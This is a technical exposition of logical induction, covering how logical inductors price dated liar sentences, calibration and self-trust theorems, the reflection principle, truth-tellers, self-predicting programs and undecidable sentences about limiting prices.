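Random rounding works better than ordinary rounding for the dated liar. Suppose the threshold is 0.805. Ordinary rounding to two decimals turns prices just below the threshold into 0.80 and prices just above it into 0.81, so every sentence in the 0.80 group is true and every sentence in the 0.81 group is false. Random rounding sends each price to 0.80 or 0.81 with nearly equal chances, whichever side of the threshold it is on, so both groups contain about the same share of true sentences as the whole sequence. The observer makes the random draw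 after the price has settled the sentence's truth, so the draw cannot change whether it is true.

Random rounding works because the published forecasts are already accurate in a smoothed sense, which Kakade and Foster call weak calibration. A test is a function w that assigns each forecast a weight between 0 and 1, and its slope must stay below some fixed bound. A forecasting rule is weakly calibrated if, for every such test and every sequence of outcomes, the average of

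w(forecast) · (outcome − forecast)

over all days tends to 0. They prove that a rule with no randomness can achieve this, at a rate that does not depend on the sequence. If an observer rounds to a grid with spacing ε, the ordinary calibration error is then at most ε in the long run, with probability tending to 1.

Computing such forecasts may be hard in general. Hazan and Kakade show in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that an efficient algorithm with a low weak-calibration rate would yield an efficient algorithm for finding approximate Nash equilibria, the stable outcomes of games. Every problem in the class PPAD could then be solved in polynomial time, which they consider unlikely.

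### Continuous tests

The survey *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) credits a version of the result on smoothed calibration independently to Kakade and Foster and to Vovk and co-authors, who reached it by way of betting. Vovk and colleagues, whose forecaster keeps any continuous bettor's capital from growing, turn this into a statement about calibration by choosing a bettor who profits from miscalibration. Let I be a continuous bump that equals 1 at some forecast, such as 0.3, and 0 outside a small neighbourhood of it. On each round the bettor stakes the fraction ε·I(forecast) of its capital on the event. If events with forecasts near 0.3 happen too often, its capital grows exponentially. If its capital has never exceeded C times its starting value, the average amount by which outcomes exceed forecasts near 0.3 is at most

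(ln C)/(ε·N) + ε,

where N is the total weight of the bump over all rounds so far.

The forecaster faces a mixture of such bettors, with bumps at different forecasts and stakes in both directions. If 100 bettors start with equal shares of the capital and the total never grows, none can multiply its share by more than 100. This gives a bound of about 0.015 when ε = 0.01 and N = 100,000. The proof fails for sharp intervals, such as "below 0.5" and "0.5 or above", in place of the bumps, and Dawid's example shows that no other proof can work for them.

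The bumps are needed because a forecaster can get the overall average right and still forecast badly. Vovk gives the example of a forecaster who announces one half on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome, as 0 or 1. Positive and negative errors cancel, so the total error never exceeds one half, but if rainy and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is completely wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly point out that a reasoner can improve its calibration at 80 percent by giving that probability to things it is sure are true. This is why their theorems allow so many weightings.

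Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart later connected these results. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* shows that smooth calibration is essentially equivalent to weak calibration. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* derives the classic randomized result and the deterministic smoothed ones from a single argument. The classic result uses a minimax theorem, while the deterministic ones use a fixed point, as logical induction's price-setting algorithm does.

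Logical inductors pass a wider range of tests than weakly calibrated forecasters, but with a weaker guarantee. Weak calibration averages over all days, so errors on a vanishing fraction of them make no difference. Recurring Unbiasedness covers any infinite selection of days that a trader can compute, however sparse, and allows ramps that grow steeper without limit, but it guarantees only that the bias keeps returning to 0. The forecasters in these games also see each outcome before they make the next forecast, while a market may not receive the truth value of χ_n for a very long time.

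Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that a calibrated procedure remains calibrated under every bounded scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. This result includes deterministic procedures with smoothed calibration. They also prove that calibration in this broad sense is equivalent to having no long-run regret, for anyone with bounded utilities who takes the best action according to the forecasts.

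For a deterministic forecaster, the smoothing still matters to someone who acts on the prices, because a decision can depend on a sharp cutoff. Suppose someone can buy a share in each dated liar for a fixed 80 cents and buys only when the market's price is above 0.8. Every share this person buys is worthless, and every share they decline at a price below 0.8 would have paid a dollar.

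## What the inductor believes about its own present and future prices

The price list for day n shows whether the price of χ_n is below its threshold. The same list contains prices for sentences about the list itself, such as "the price of χ_n today is below 0.8", and these show how accurately the inductor assesses its own prices. They become accurate in the long run, except where a price is so close to the threshold that a liar sentence rules out any accurate answer.

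### Knowing a price to within a margin

A logical inductor may misprice any single sentence. On day 50, for example, it may misprice the claim "the price of φ on day 50 is above 0.7", where φ is some sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem, called Introspection, about sequences of such claims, one for each day.

Let φ_1, φ_2, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let a_n and b_n be the ends of an interval, which may vary from day to day and depend continuously on the prices. Choose an efficiently computable sequence of margins δ_n, positive rational numbers that tend to 0. Then there are errors ε_n, also tending to 0, such that on every day n:

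- if P_n(φ_n) is inside the interval and more than δ_n from both ends, the price of "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n" is above 1 − ε_n
- if P_n(φ_n) is outside the interval and at least δ_n from both ends, the price of that claim is below ε_n

Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the margin on some late day is 0.01. If the price of φ_n is 0.7, the claim that this price lies in the interval is priced near 1, and if the price of φ_n is 0.9, the claim is priced near 0. If the price of φ_n is 0.795, it is within 0.01 of the endpoint 0.8, so the theorem doesn't determine the claim's price. The margin shrinks over time, and once it is below 0.005, the claim is also priced near 1 when the price of φ_n is 0.795.

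The proof uses a trader whose purchases depend on the current price of φ_n. When that price is inside the interval, the trader buys shares in the claim "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n". The number of shares ramps up from zero at the ends of the interval to one when the price is at least δ_n from both ends. The trader buys only when the claim is true, so every share will pay a dollar. If the claim cost less than 90 cents on infinitely many days when the ramp was at one full share, the trader could exploit the market by buying one share at a time. A second trader sells the claim when the price is outside the interval, again with a ramp.

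### A dated liar inside the margin

For a dated liar, the claim "P_n(χ_n) < p" is provably equivalent to χ_n, so the two have nearly the same price on late days. Since the price of χ_n tends to p, the claim's price does too. With a threshold of 0.8, the inductor is about 80 percent confident on late days that the price of χ_n is below 0.8.

This does not contradict the Introspection theorem. For any permitted choice of margins δ_n, the price of χ_n is within δ_n of p from some day on, so the theorem implies nothing about which side of p it is on. If the price stayed outside the margin, the claim would have to cost nearly a dollar or nearly nothing, and there would be a contradiction.

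The inductor still knows the price closely. If the margins are 2^−n, the price is eventually always within 2^−n of p, which puts it well inside the interval from p − 2·2^−n to p + 2·2^−n. The theorem then makes the inductor nearly certain that the price lies in that tiny interval. With a threshold of 0.8, its beliefs about the price of χ_n look like this:

| Claim about the price of χ_n on day n | Limit of the claim's own price on day n |
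|---|---|
| It is between 0.79 and 0.81 | 1 |
| It is below 0.7 | 0 |
| It is below 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It is 0.8 or above | 0.2 |

The contradiction for an ideal reasoner depended on the inference that if its credence is just below the threshold, the reasoner is certain that it is below. This inference fails for a logical inductor. A price of 0.7999999 doesn't make the inductor certain that the price is below 0.8, but it does make the inductor nearly certain that the price is below 0.81.

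The inductor cannot simply compare the price of χ_n with 0.8, because it has to price that comparison in the same list that contains the price of χ_n. Someone reading the finished list can make the comparison easily. Suppose the price of χ_n were 0.7999999, and the inductor used the comparison to raise the price of "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" to 1. The two sentences are provably equivalent, so a trader could buy χ_n for about 80 cents and sell the other for a dollar, for a guaranteed profit of about 20 cents. Raising the price of χ_n to 1 as well would remove that profit but make both sentences false.

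### The expected value of a price

Introspection concerns yes-or-no claims about a price. The inductor also has a best estimate of the price as a number, which requires a definition of expected value. Garrabrant and colleagues define expected value for logically uncertain variables, which are formulas that provably pick out exactly one number. "The price of φ on day n" is such a variable, since the algorithm outputs exactly one price for φ that day.

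In probability theory, the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives, for each x, the probability that X is greater than x. The inductor approximates this area with k strips of equal width. Its expected value for X on day n, at precision k, is

(1/k) · (P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/k") + … + P_n("X > (k − 1)/k")).

The expectation E_n(X) uses k = n, so it becomes more precise each day. The expected value could exceed 1 under a more obvious definition, which divides the range into intervals and weights each by the price of "X is in this interval". Until the market's prices reflect that X has only one value, several intervals might have high prices at once.

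For a late dated liar with threshold 0.8, let X be its price on that day, and estimate the expected value of X with ten strips. The eight claims from "X > 0" to "X > 0.7" cost about a dollar each. The claim "X > 0.8" implies that χ_n is false, so it costs at most about 20 cents, and "X > 0.9" costs almost nothing. The expected value is therefore between 0.80 and about 0.82, and the excess over 0.80 disappears as the strips get finer.

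The inductor's estimate of its own current price becomes arbitrarily accurate as n grows, with P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n(P_n(φ_n)) for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences. Unlike Introspection, this theorem needs no margin. If the inductor is unsure whether a price is just above or just below 0.8, the possible prices are almost equal, so the doubt barely affects their average. Its estimates of its own estimates also become arbitrarily accurate, with E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n(E_n(X_n)) for every efficiently computable sequence of such variables.

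### Why exact self-knowledge is inconsistent

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* tests principles that require a reasoner to know its own certainties exactly, without the margin, against a small set of axioms. These include the usual rules for finite probabilities and a rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1, including what it proves about probability itself. The principle "whoever is certain of a sentence is certain of being certain of it" contradicts these axioms. The proof uses a sentence λ that is equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1".

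Negative introspection fails too. A reasoner who obeys the axioms cannot also adopt the axiom that anyone who is less than certain of a sentence is certain that they are less than certain of it. The reasoner can safely adopt one related principle, that anyone who is certain that they are certain of a sentence is certain of it. The paper notes that its results agree with Timothy Williamson's view, which he defends on other grounds, that people are not always in a position to know their own states of mind.

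A dated version of λ shows how a logical inductor avoids the contradiction. Let λ_n be provably equivalent to "the price of λ_n on day n is less than 1". Its price on day n tends to 1, because λ_n is true whenever that price is less than 1, so traders would buy it. The claim "the price of λ_n on day n is exactly 1" is equivalent to the negation of λ_n, so its price tends to 0.

Suppose the price of λ_n on some late day is exactly 1. The inductor is then certain of λ_n and almost certain that it isn't certain, so it violates the exact principle about as badly as possible. But it is also almost certain, correctly, that the price is above 0.99. Its only mistake about the price is to take 1 for a number slightly below 1.

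### No expected change in price

The inductor also has beliefs about its future prices. For each day n, let f(n) be a later day, such as n + 1, 2n or 2^n. Garrabrant and colleagues call f a deferral function if a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), which lets a trader keep track of when a deferred day arrives. They prove that for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

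P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)).

By the No Expected Net Update theorem, today's price of a sentence is, in the long run, the inductor's current estimate of its later price. "Logical Induction" compares this to a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, and so should already be convinced. The price may still change a great deal. If φ_n costs 50 cents today, the inductor may be sure that the price will be either $0 or $1 by day f(n), as long as it considers the two about equally likely.

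This holds, again, because a trader could otherwise profit. The expected later price is an average of the prices of claims about day f(n), so a trader can buy or sell it as a bundle of shares. Suppose φ_n costs 60 cents on day n and the bundle costs 70. The trader buys φ_n and sells the bundle. On day f(n), the bundle concerns that day's price, which the inductor estimates accurately, so φ_n and the bundle now cost nearly the same. The trader reverses both trades and keeps about 10 cents. The trader doesn't need a proof or refutation of φ_n, so the theorem also covers sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes.

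Garrabrant and colleagues base their proof on a more general result, Preemptive Learning. If an inductor will always eventually raise the price of φ_n to at least some level on or after day n, its prices on day n already approach or exceed that level. A corresponding result holds for prices that will always eventually fall.

### A liar about a later day

No Expected Net Update gives a price for liar sentences that refer to the future. Let η_n be provably equivalent to "the price of η_n on day f(n) is less than p". With f(n) = 2n and p = 0.8, η_1000 refers to its own price on day 2,000, and we want to find its price on day 1,000.

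On day 2n, η_n acts like a dated liar, so for large n its price that day is close to 0.8. So the claim "the price of η_n on day 2n is between 0.79 and 0.81" is true for all sufficiently large n. Running the algorithm would prove each such claim, and a program can write the claims down quickly, so the inductor learns the pattern and becomes nearly certain of each claim by day n. The same argument works for narrower intervals around 0.8, so the inductor's day-n expectation of the day-2n price tends to 0.8. By No Expected Net Update, the price on day n also tends to 0.8.

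Garrabrant and colleagues offer a human version of this problem. A friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 percent. Your confidence should fall if you become sure the claim is true, and rise if you become sure it is false. They conclude that you should end up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show. You can work this out today, so 80 percent is already a sensible answer.

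The price of η_n also behaves as the theorem requires after day 2n. Once the deductive process has settled the sentence, its price moves to 1 or 0. The inductor assigns these outcomes probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.2, so the expected price is about 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8.

### Trust in later prices

A reasoner can expect its probabilities to stay the same on average and still distrust its future self. In their shorter presentation, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who gives φ a probability of one half. It is sure that it will later learn whether φ is true and then "react insanely" by assigning φ a probability of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later probability is 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, the same as its current one, even though it believes its later opinion will be completely wrong.

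Trust requires a link between the later price and the truth. In deductive logic, the corresponding principle is "if I prove φ, then φ is true". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently strong theory cannot prove this about itself, even when φ is a contradiction. A natural replacement uses a high probability instead of a proof. If the reasoner learns that it will later give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least about p.

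The Self-Trust theorem is a smoothed form of this idea. Write 1(φ_n) for the variable that equals 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, and let R_n be the ramp Ind_δn(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n), which is 0 unless the later price is above p_n and 1 if it is more than δ_n above. For every efficiently computable sequence of sentences and of ramp widths δ_n, and for thresholds p_n that may depend continuously on the prices,

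E_n(1(φ_n) · R_n) ≳ p_n · E_n(R_n).

The symbol ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side tends to 0.

The formula can be read as a comparison of two contracts. The first pays R_n dollars if φ_n is true and nothing otherwise. The second pays p_n · R_n dollars in either case. According to the theorem, the first contract is eventually worth at least as much as the second, apart from a vanishing error. Suppose p_n is 0.95, φ_n costs only 20 cents today, and the expected value of R_n is 0.1, meaning roughly a 10 percent chance that the later price will be above 95 cents. The first contract must then be worth at least about 9.5 cents. So the inductor considers φ_n unlikely overall, but at least 95 percent likely in the cases where the later price will be above 95 cents.

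The reasoner who reacts insanely fails this test. With p_n = 0.9, the ramp is 1 exactly when φ is false. The first contract never pays, while the second is worth 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45.

The proof of the theorem starts on day f(n), when traders can read the price of φ_n and compute R_n. If R_n is positive, the price of φ_n is above p_n, so the first contract is worth at least p_n · R_n on that day, up to a small error. If R_n is zero, both contracts are worthless. Preemptive Learning then extends the comparison back to day n.

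The theorem compares products and does not divide by the expected value of R_n. When that value tends to 0, both contracts become nearly worthless, and the theorem places no limit on what the inductor believes about φ_n in the rare cases where R_n is positive.

### The exception for paradoxes

Without smoothing, the trust principle is false for liar sentences. With a threshold of 0.5, the liar sentence η_n is true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below 0.5. If the inductor learns on day n that this later price will be at least 0.5, it can infer that η_n is false, so it should give η_n a probability of 0. But the principle requires a probability of at least about 0.5.

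Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor does make this inference. The sentence "η_n, and the price of η_n on day f(n) is at least 0.5" contradicts itself, so it is refutable for every n and its price tends to 0. The condition "the price of η_n on day f(n) is at least 0.5" is equivalent to the negation of η_n, and its price is about 0.5. The conditional probability of η_n given this condition is the first price divided by the second, which is close to 0/0.5 = 0.

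If the inductor instead learns only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, the probability of η_n stays at about 0.5, because the inductor was already nearly certain that the price would be that close. The table compares several conditions. Its last column gives the probability of η_n, which is the third column divided by the second.

| What the inductor learns about the later price | Probability of the condition | Probability of the condition together with η_n | Probability of η_n given the condition |
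|---|---|---|---|
| It is at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| It is below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| It is between 0.49 and 0.51 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Self-Trust theorem uses only ramps, which cannot separate the first two rows. Let p_n be 0.5 and the ramp width 0.01. The later price of η_n is so close to 0.5 that the ramp is almost 0 even if the price is slightly above 0.5, so both contracts are nearly worthless and the inequality holds trivially. Now let p_n be 0.49 and the width 0.005. The ramp reaches 1 at 0.495, so it is 1 whether the later price is just below or just above 0.5. The first contract is worth about 0.5 and the second about 0.49, so the inequality holds by about 0.01.

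The proof needs the ramp for the same reason. On day f(n), it uses R_n as the size of a trade, and a trader's orders must depend continuously on the price, so a test that jumps at 0.5 would not work. No other proof could avoid the ramp, because the first row of the table is a counterexample to the sharp version.

Garrabrant and colleagues regard the exception as desirable. When the present inductor learns which side of 0.5 the later price will fall on, it gains information that the later inductor could not use when setting that price. A reasoner who ignored this information to agree with its later self would make an avoidable mistake. For ordinary sentences, knowing which side of a threshold the price will fall on gives no such information.

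### The reflection principle

Philosophers discuss a similar requirement for people. The philosopher van Fraassen (1995) defends and generalizes a principle called Reflection, which he had proposed in an earlier paper, "Belief and the Will". In its original form, a reasoner's present probability for φ, given that her later probability for φ will be exactly a, should itself be a:

Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) = a) = a,

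provided that the condition has a positive probability. Spohn (2023) calls it the basic principle of Bayesian auto-epistemology, which concerns a reasoner's opinions about her own opinions.

A related form of the principle requires the current credence in a proposition to equal the expected future credence. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* uses this form as a rough statement of the principle. By the No Expected Net Update theorem, a logical inductor satisfies it in the long run, even for liar sentences. The conditional form is more demanding, since the reasoner who reacts insanely satisfies the expected-value form but not the conditional one.

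A logical inductor departs from the conditional form of Reflection when the probability of a liar sentence is conditioned on its exact future price. If the later price of η_n will be exactly 0.5, then η_n is false and its conditional probability should be 0, but Reflection would require 0.5. The inductor still trusts its later price if the condition is only that the price will be very close to 0.5.

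Replacing the exact value with an interval is not enough. Campbell-Moore considered a variant in which the reasoner learns that her later probability for φ will be between a and b inclusive, and should then give φ a probability in that range. For η_n and the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, the condition still implies that η_n is false, so the right probability is 0, which is outside the interval. This happens because the interval has a sharp end at the liar's threshold, and widening it at the other end does not help.

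A same-time version of Reflection uses the agent's current probabilities instead of its later ones. It requires Pr(φ | Pr(φ) = a) = a whenever the condition has positive probability. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* reports that van Fraassen considered this part of his principle uncontroversial, then proves that it contradicts the paper's axioms.

The proof again uses a sentence λ equivalent to "λ has probability less than 1". Suppose the claim "λ has probability 1" has positive probability. By the same-time principle, λ has probability 1 given that claim. But the claim contradicts λ, so the probability of λ given the claim must be 0. The claim therefore has probability 0. Since the claim is equivalent to the negation of λ, λ has probability 1. This conclusion is a theorem, and theorems receive probability 1, so the claim has probability 1 as well as 0.

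The paper also uses this result against the original principle. If a reasoner receives no new evidence between now and later, and has no other reason to change her mind, her later probabilities will be the same as her present ones, so the principle about later probabilities leads to the same trouble. A logical inductor avoids it because its trust applies only to smoothed conditions and allows errors that shrink over time.

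Most critics of Reflection have a different worry, which doesn't involve self-reference. Someone who knows she will take a drug that makes people confident they can fly should not now trust that future confidence. Van Fraassen compares most of the critics' examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that his judgement would fail when he heard the Sirens. Briggs explains that such cases matter beyond Reflection because arguments in which a bookmaker profits by betting with someone at different times support both Reflection and conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on evidence. If Reflection is not a requirement of rationality, those arguments become suspect.

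The trader who buys φ_n on day n and reverses the trade on day f(n) is a bookmaker of this kind. A critic could therefore ask why a reasoner who foresees a lapse should have to guard against such a trader. The Self-Trust theorem does not answer that question, because it applies only to reasoners whose later prices also cannot be exploited by any efficient trader. An algorithm whose prices repeatedly failed in a predictable and profitable way would not be a logical inductor.

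Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every price on day 23 to 0, and the theorems would still hold, since they constrain beliefs only in the long run. On day 22, the inductor could expect the next day's prices to be nonsense and ignore them.

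## Truth-tellers, loops of sentences, and claims about the limiting price

The price of a dated liar tends to its threshold because any other price would undermine itself and let traders profit. This argument can fail for other sentences about prices. A truth-teller's price can confirm itself, and the deductive process may never settle a sentence about all days at once, in which case traders never collect on it.

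Garrabrant and colleagues state the convergence result only for dated liars, but one of their general theorems, Affine Provability Induction, covers many other cases. It concerns bundles of cash and shares whose quantities may vary continuously with the prices, within a fixed bound. If the nth bundle is worth b dollars in every world consistent with the theory, its price on day n tends to b. The results for truth-tellers and loops follow from this theorem by short derivations, but are not among the theorems in the paper.

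### Truth-tellers

Let τ_n be a sentence for which the theory proves

τ_n ↔ P_n(τ_n) > p.

Consider a bundle made up of one dollar minus one share of τ_n, scaled by the ramp Ind_δ(P_n(τ_n) > p). If the ramp is positive, the price is above p, so τ_n is true and the dollar and the share cancel. If the ramp is zero, the bundle is empty. It is worth 0 in every consistent world, so its price tends to 0:

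Ind_δ(P_n(τ_n) > p) · (1 − P_n(τ_n)) ≈ 0.

A product is close to 0 only if one of its factors is, so on late days a price clearly above p must be close to 1. By the same argument with the opposite ramp, a price clearly below p must be close to 0. The only possible limit points of the price are therefore 0, p and 1.

By the same calculation, a dated liar's price would have to be close to 1 if it were clearly below p, and close to 0 if it were clearly above p. Both are impossible, which leaves only p. For a truth-teller, all three values are consistent, so the argument does not determine which one is the price.

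Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and there is only one trader, which buys Ind_0.1(P_n(τ_n) > 0.8) shares and sells Ind_0.1(P_n(τ_n) < 0.8) shares. The price-adjustment map has three fixed points. At 0.8 the trader orders nothing, at 1 it pays a dollar for a share worth a dollar, and at 0 it gives away a worthless share. On day 10, the search accepts only prices in three short intervals, one next to 0, one around 0.8 and one next to 1, and the algorithm uses the first acceptable price it finds.

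With the full range of traders, some logical inductors price every truth-teller at 1. One such algorithm always sets the price of τ_n on day n to 1 and searches only for the other prices. This makes τ_n true, with a short proof because the rule is written into the program. If the deductive process lists τ_n by day n, a share costs a dollar and is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so nobody gains or loses by trading it, and the rest of the construction works as before. An algorithm that always sets the price to 0 also works, with the negation of τ_n as the theorem. So does one that uses 1 on even days and 0 on odd days, so the price of τ_n on day n need not converge as n grows. Saul Kripke's theory of truth leaves a similar freedom for the ordinary truth-teller, "This sentence is true", because it allows several fixed points.

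The argument does not rule out prices near the 0.8 threshold either. If the price of τ_n stayed near 0.8, Recurring Unbiasedness would require that, on infinitely many days, about 80 percent of the truth-tellers up to that day be true. The price would then have to be just above 0.8 about 80 percent of the time, in a pattern that no efficient trader could exploit.

### Loops

Two sentences can refer to each other's prices instead of their own. Let α_n and β_n satisfy

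α_n ↔ P_n(β_n) < 1/2 and β_n ↔ P_n(α_n) ≥ 1/2.

A version of the diagonal lemma for two formulas yields such pairs. On late days, Affine Provability Induction again ties each price to the other:

- If β_n costs clearly less than 50 cents, α_n is true, so its price is near 1. But then β_n is true and its price is near 1 too, a contradiction.
- If β_n costs clearly more than 50 cents, α_n is false, so its price is near 0. But then β_n is false and its price is near 0, again a contradiction.

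The price of β_n therefore tends to one half. If the price of α_n were clearly above one half, β_n would be true and its price would be near 1. If the price of α_n were clearly below one half, the price of β_n would be near 0. Both cases contradict a price near one half for β_n, so the price of α_n also tends to one half.

When the thresholds differ, each sentence's price tends to the threshold in the other sentence, because that is the threshold it is compared with. Suppose α_n is true when the price of β_n is below 0.3, and β_n is true when the price of α_n is at least 0.8. The same cases show that the price of α_n tends to 0.8 and the price of β_n to 0.3.

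The outcome changes if both sentences use "less than", so that each is true exactly when the other is priced below 50 cents. Then α_n can be true at a price near 1 while β_n is false at a price near 0, the reverse can hold, or both prices can be near one half. In general, if a loop has an odd number of "less than" links, following it all the way round reverses the initial assumption, and every price tends to the threshold it is compared with. An even number confirms the assumption, and the loop behaves like a truth-teller.

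### Programs that predict themselves

Scott Garrabrant has described several programs that look up a logical inductor's prices for sentences about their own output. The simplest looks up the day-n price of "this program outputs *left* on day n". It outputs *left* if the price is below 0.5 and *right* otherwise, so it does the opposite of what the market predicts. The sentence is a dated liar with threshold 0.5, and its price tends to 0.5. If the threshold were 0.3, the price would tend to 0.3.

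For efficient traders, self-prediction can thus replace a coin toss, weighted or fair. It is still worse than a real coin toss, because the program may output *left* many times in a row and anyone with the time to run the market can predict every output. Long runs are possible because the frequency of *left* only has to keep returning to the threshold.

A program that did what the market predicted would create a truth-teller. It could output *left* forever or *right* forever, and the market would be correct either way. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling when a program is trying to make good choices. Suppose *left* always wins a game and *right* wins half the time, and the program picks whichever move has the higher conditional probability of winning according to the market. The market may price a win given *left* at almost nothing. The program then always goes right, so no trader ever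 gets to show that *left* would have won.

A remedy is to add two exploration rules. If the price of "the program goes left" is below a small number ε, the program goes left, and if the price of "the program goes right" is below ε, it goes right. Otherwise it takes the option that looks better. Each rule works like a dated liar with threshold ε and prevents the program from always choosing the same side. The program now tries *left* often enough for the market to learn that *left* wins, and ends up going left with probability 1 − ε. It then goes right only when the price of "the program goes right" is below ε.

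Another version keeps the exploration rules but replaces the comparison. It asks how likely it is to have gone left given that it won, and goes left with that probability. If the price of *left* is q, the probability of *left* given a win is

q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q/(1 + q),

which equals q only when q is 0 or 1. Exploration excludes 0, so this program also ends up going left with probability 1 − ε.

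Shrinking ε over time on a simple schedule such as ε = 1/n fails. On days 2, 4, 8, 16, …, a trader could hold the price of *left* just above ε, so the program never explores on those days. The trader overpays for a false sentence, but only by about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars in total if it buys one share each time. Other traders could keep *left* looking worse than *right*, and they would lose nothing on bets about *left* because the program never goes left. To avoid this, a program must explore infinitely often on every easily computable set of days, which it can do while exploring on a vanishing fraction of all days.

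### Sentences without a date

Running the algorithm up to day n settles any claim about that day's prices, but there may be no finite run that settles a claim without a date. For example, let σ be provably equivalent to "the price of σ is below one half on every day", and let μ be provably equivalent to "the limiting price of μ is below one half". No finite run can confirm either sentence.

Both sentences have limiting prices, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of any fixed sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying at 40 and selling at 60, without waiting for a proof. They also prove, in their Non-Dogmatism theorem, that the limiting price is below 1 if the theory cannot prove the sentence, and above 0 if the theory cannot refute it.

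To see why, suppose the theory cannot refute φ but its price tends to 0. A trader with one dollar buys a share once the price is below 50 cents, another once it is below 25 cents, another once it is below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but it acquires an unlimited number of shares. Since the theory cannot refute φ, there is always a remaining world where φ is true and each share is worth a dollar. The trader's possible gains are therefore unlimited, and it exploits the market even if no share ever pays out. (A proper trader uses ramps instead of sharp tests.) The theorem restricts only the limit, so the price may still be 0 or 1 on particular days.

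Consider σ first, and assume that the theory proves only true sentences. If the price of σ is at least one half on some day, σ is false. The theory can refute it by running the algorithm up to that day, so the price of σ tends to 0. If the price stays below one half forever, σ is true, so the theory cannot refute it. The theory cannot prove it either, because the price of a theorem tends to 1. By Non-Dogmatism the limiting price is above 0, and it is at most one half because every daily price is below one half.

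Whether σ is true depends on the inductor. Overwriting the price of σ on day 5 with 0.9 makes σ false, and the market is still a logical inductor after a change on one day. To make σ true, we can add an extra trader to the algorithm's combined trader. This trader orders 50·(0.25 − x) shares of σ at price x, so it buys below 0.25 and sells above it.

The search keeps the traders' total gains to at most one dollar, and the budgeted traders can lose at most two, so the extra trader can never be more than three dollars ahead in any remaining world. While σ is undecided, it is true in some of these worlds and false in others. If we give a true σ weight 1/4 and a false σ weight 3/4, the extra trader's average gain on a day with price x is

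50·(0.25 − x)².

This is never negative, so the running total cannot fall. At a price of 0.5, the total would rise by $3.125 in one day, more than the trader can gain, so the price stays below 0.5. The daily gains must also have a finite sum, so the price tends to 0.25. The extra trader can lose at most $9, so no one else can win unlimited amounts from it, and the market is still a logical inductor.

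The last step is to check that σ stays undecided. Suppose the algorithm drops the extra trader if the deductive process ever proves σ, and prices σ at 0 if the process ever refutes it. If the process proved σ, the price would go towards 1 and σ would be false. If it refuted σ, the price would stay below one half and σ would be true. Either way, the theory would have proved a falsehood. So σ is true and undecidable in this market, and its limiting price is 0.25 rather than the threshold of 0.5.

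The market becomes confident of finite versions of σ, but not of σ itself. Each sentence "the price of σ is below one half on every day up to 2^n" is quick to write down and provable by running the algorithm, so its price on day n tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the same pattern for consistency. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, for any computable f, but its limiting price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1. They explain that theorems never rule out nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number and exist in some structures that satisfy the axioms. In such a structure, σ can fail on a nonstandard day that no calculation reaches.

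The sentence μ is always undecidable, again assuming that the theory proves only truths. μ is true if its limiting price is below one half and false otherwise, so a proof would make μ false by pushing the price to 1, and a refutation would make it true by pushing the price to 0. By Non-Dogmatism, the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, and the theorems don't narrow it further. An extra trader like the one above can hold the price of μ near 0.25, which makes μ true, and in another market a similar trader can hold it near 0.75, which makes μ false.

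In the market where the limit is 0.25, μ is true, but a share of μ still costs about 25 cents on every late day. Traders who know the limit cannot profit from it, because there is always a remaining world in which μ is false. The inductor's accuracy about its own current prices does not extend to their limits. On late days it assigns probability close to 1 to today's price of μ being below one half, but only about 0.25 to the limiting price being below one half.

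The exact wording of these sentences matters. "My price is below one half from some day on" is not equivalent to μ. If the price approaches one half as its limit but always stays below it, this sentence is true, but the limiting price is not below one half.

Conditioning on μ is also safe, because Non-Dogmatism keeps μ's limiting price above 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added as an axiom. When that sentence is μ, its price in the new market tends to 1. This causes no paradox, because μ refers to the old market's prices.

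### Averaging two inductors

Different logical inductors can reach different limits, and a weighted average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is not always a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* uses liar sentences to show this, answering a question from Sam Eisenstat.

The proof starts with any logical inductor P for Peano arithmetic and its dated liars φ_n with threshold 1/2. Let f(n) be the time needed to compute P_n(φ_n). The usual construction gives a stronger inductor P′ when it is modified to protect against all traders whose running time is polynomial in f(n) instead of n. These include all the ordinary efficient traders, so P′ is also a logical inductor.

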